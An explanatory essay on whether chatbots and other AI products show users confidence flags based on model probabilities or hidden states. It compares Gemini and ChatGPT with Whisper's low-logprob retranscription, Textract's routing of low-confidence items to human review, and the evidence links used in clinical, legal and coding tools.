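No large chatbot appears to show its users a flag computed from the model's output probabilities or hidden states. The best evidence is for Gemini, since Google's release notes from April 2023 to July 2026 list no such feature. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users that Gemini can hallucinate and that they should double-check what it writes about people, but doesn't mention any confidence mark. The evidence for ChatGPT is thinner. The Day After AI's blog post *How Google’s Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations* describes inline citations and a sources button in ChatGPT's search answers, and calls Gemini's post-answer check unusual. A trial of such a flag with a small group could easily go unnoticed, although a flag shown to every user of a popular chatbot would be hard to miss.

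Google runs probes on Gemini's hidden states in production, but Kramár and colleagues say the probes are meant to detect misuse, and users don't see the scores.

Internal signals are more common in software that transcribes speech or reads documents. Like a chatbot, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper writes token by token, so it also produces a probability for each token. The open-source program whisper.cpp can colour words by this probability. OpenAI's own code for Whisper uses the probabilities without showing them. By default, it transcribes a passage again at a higher temperature if the average logprob is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%.

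Document extraction is the clearest example of passing doubtful cases to people. Amazon's Textract service, which reads text and form fields from scanned pages, returns a confidence score with each item. Amazon has offered a companion service that sends low-scoring items to human reviewers. The scores come from the recognition system, but Amazon doesn't publish how it calculates them, so they don't prove that hidden-state probes work in products.

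Flags are easier to justify in these two cases than in a chatbot because a person can settle a doubtful word in seconds by listening to the recording or looking at the scanned page. Someone correcting a transcript of their own meeting may also remember what they said. A chatbot user who sees a flag on a fourteenth-century date can't check it that quickly or recall it from experience.

Tools for clinical notes and legal research tend to show professionals the evidence instead of a confidence score. Abridge, which drafts medical notes from recorded visits, lets doctors trace a phrase in the note back to the conversation. Legal research services link their answers to the cases they cite, and long-established citators mark cases that later courts have overruled. Those marks describe the case's legal standing, not the model's confidence in its summary. Coding tools rely heavily on compilers and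 tests, which can expose an error whatever probability the model gave to the faulty line. None of these checks requires access to a model's internal states, so they also work with closed models.
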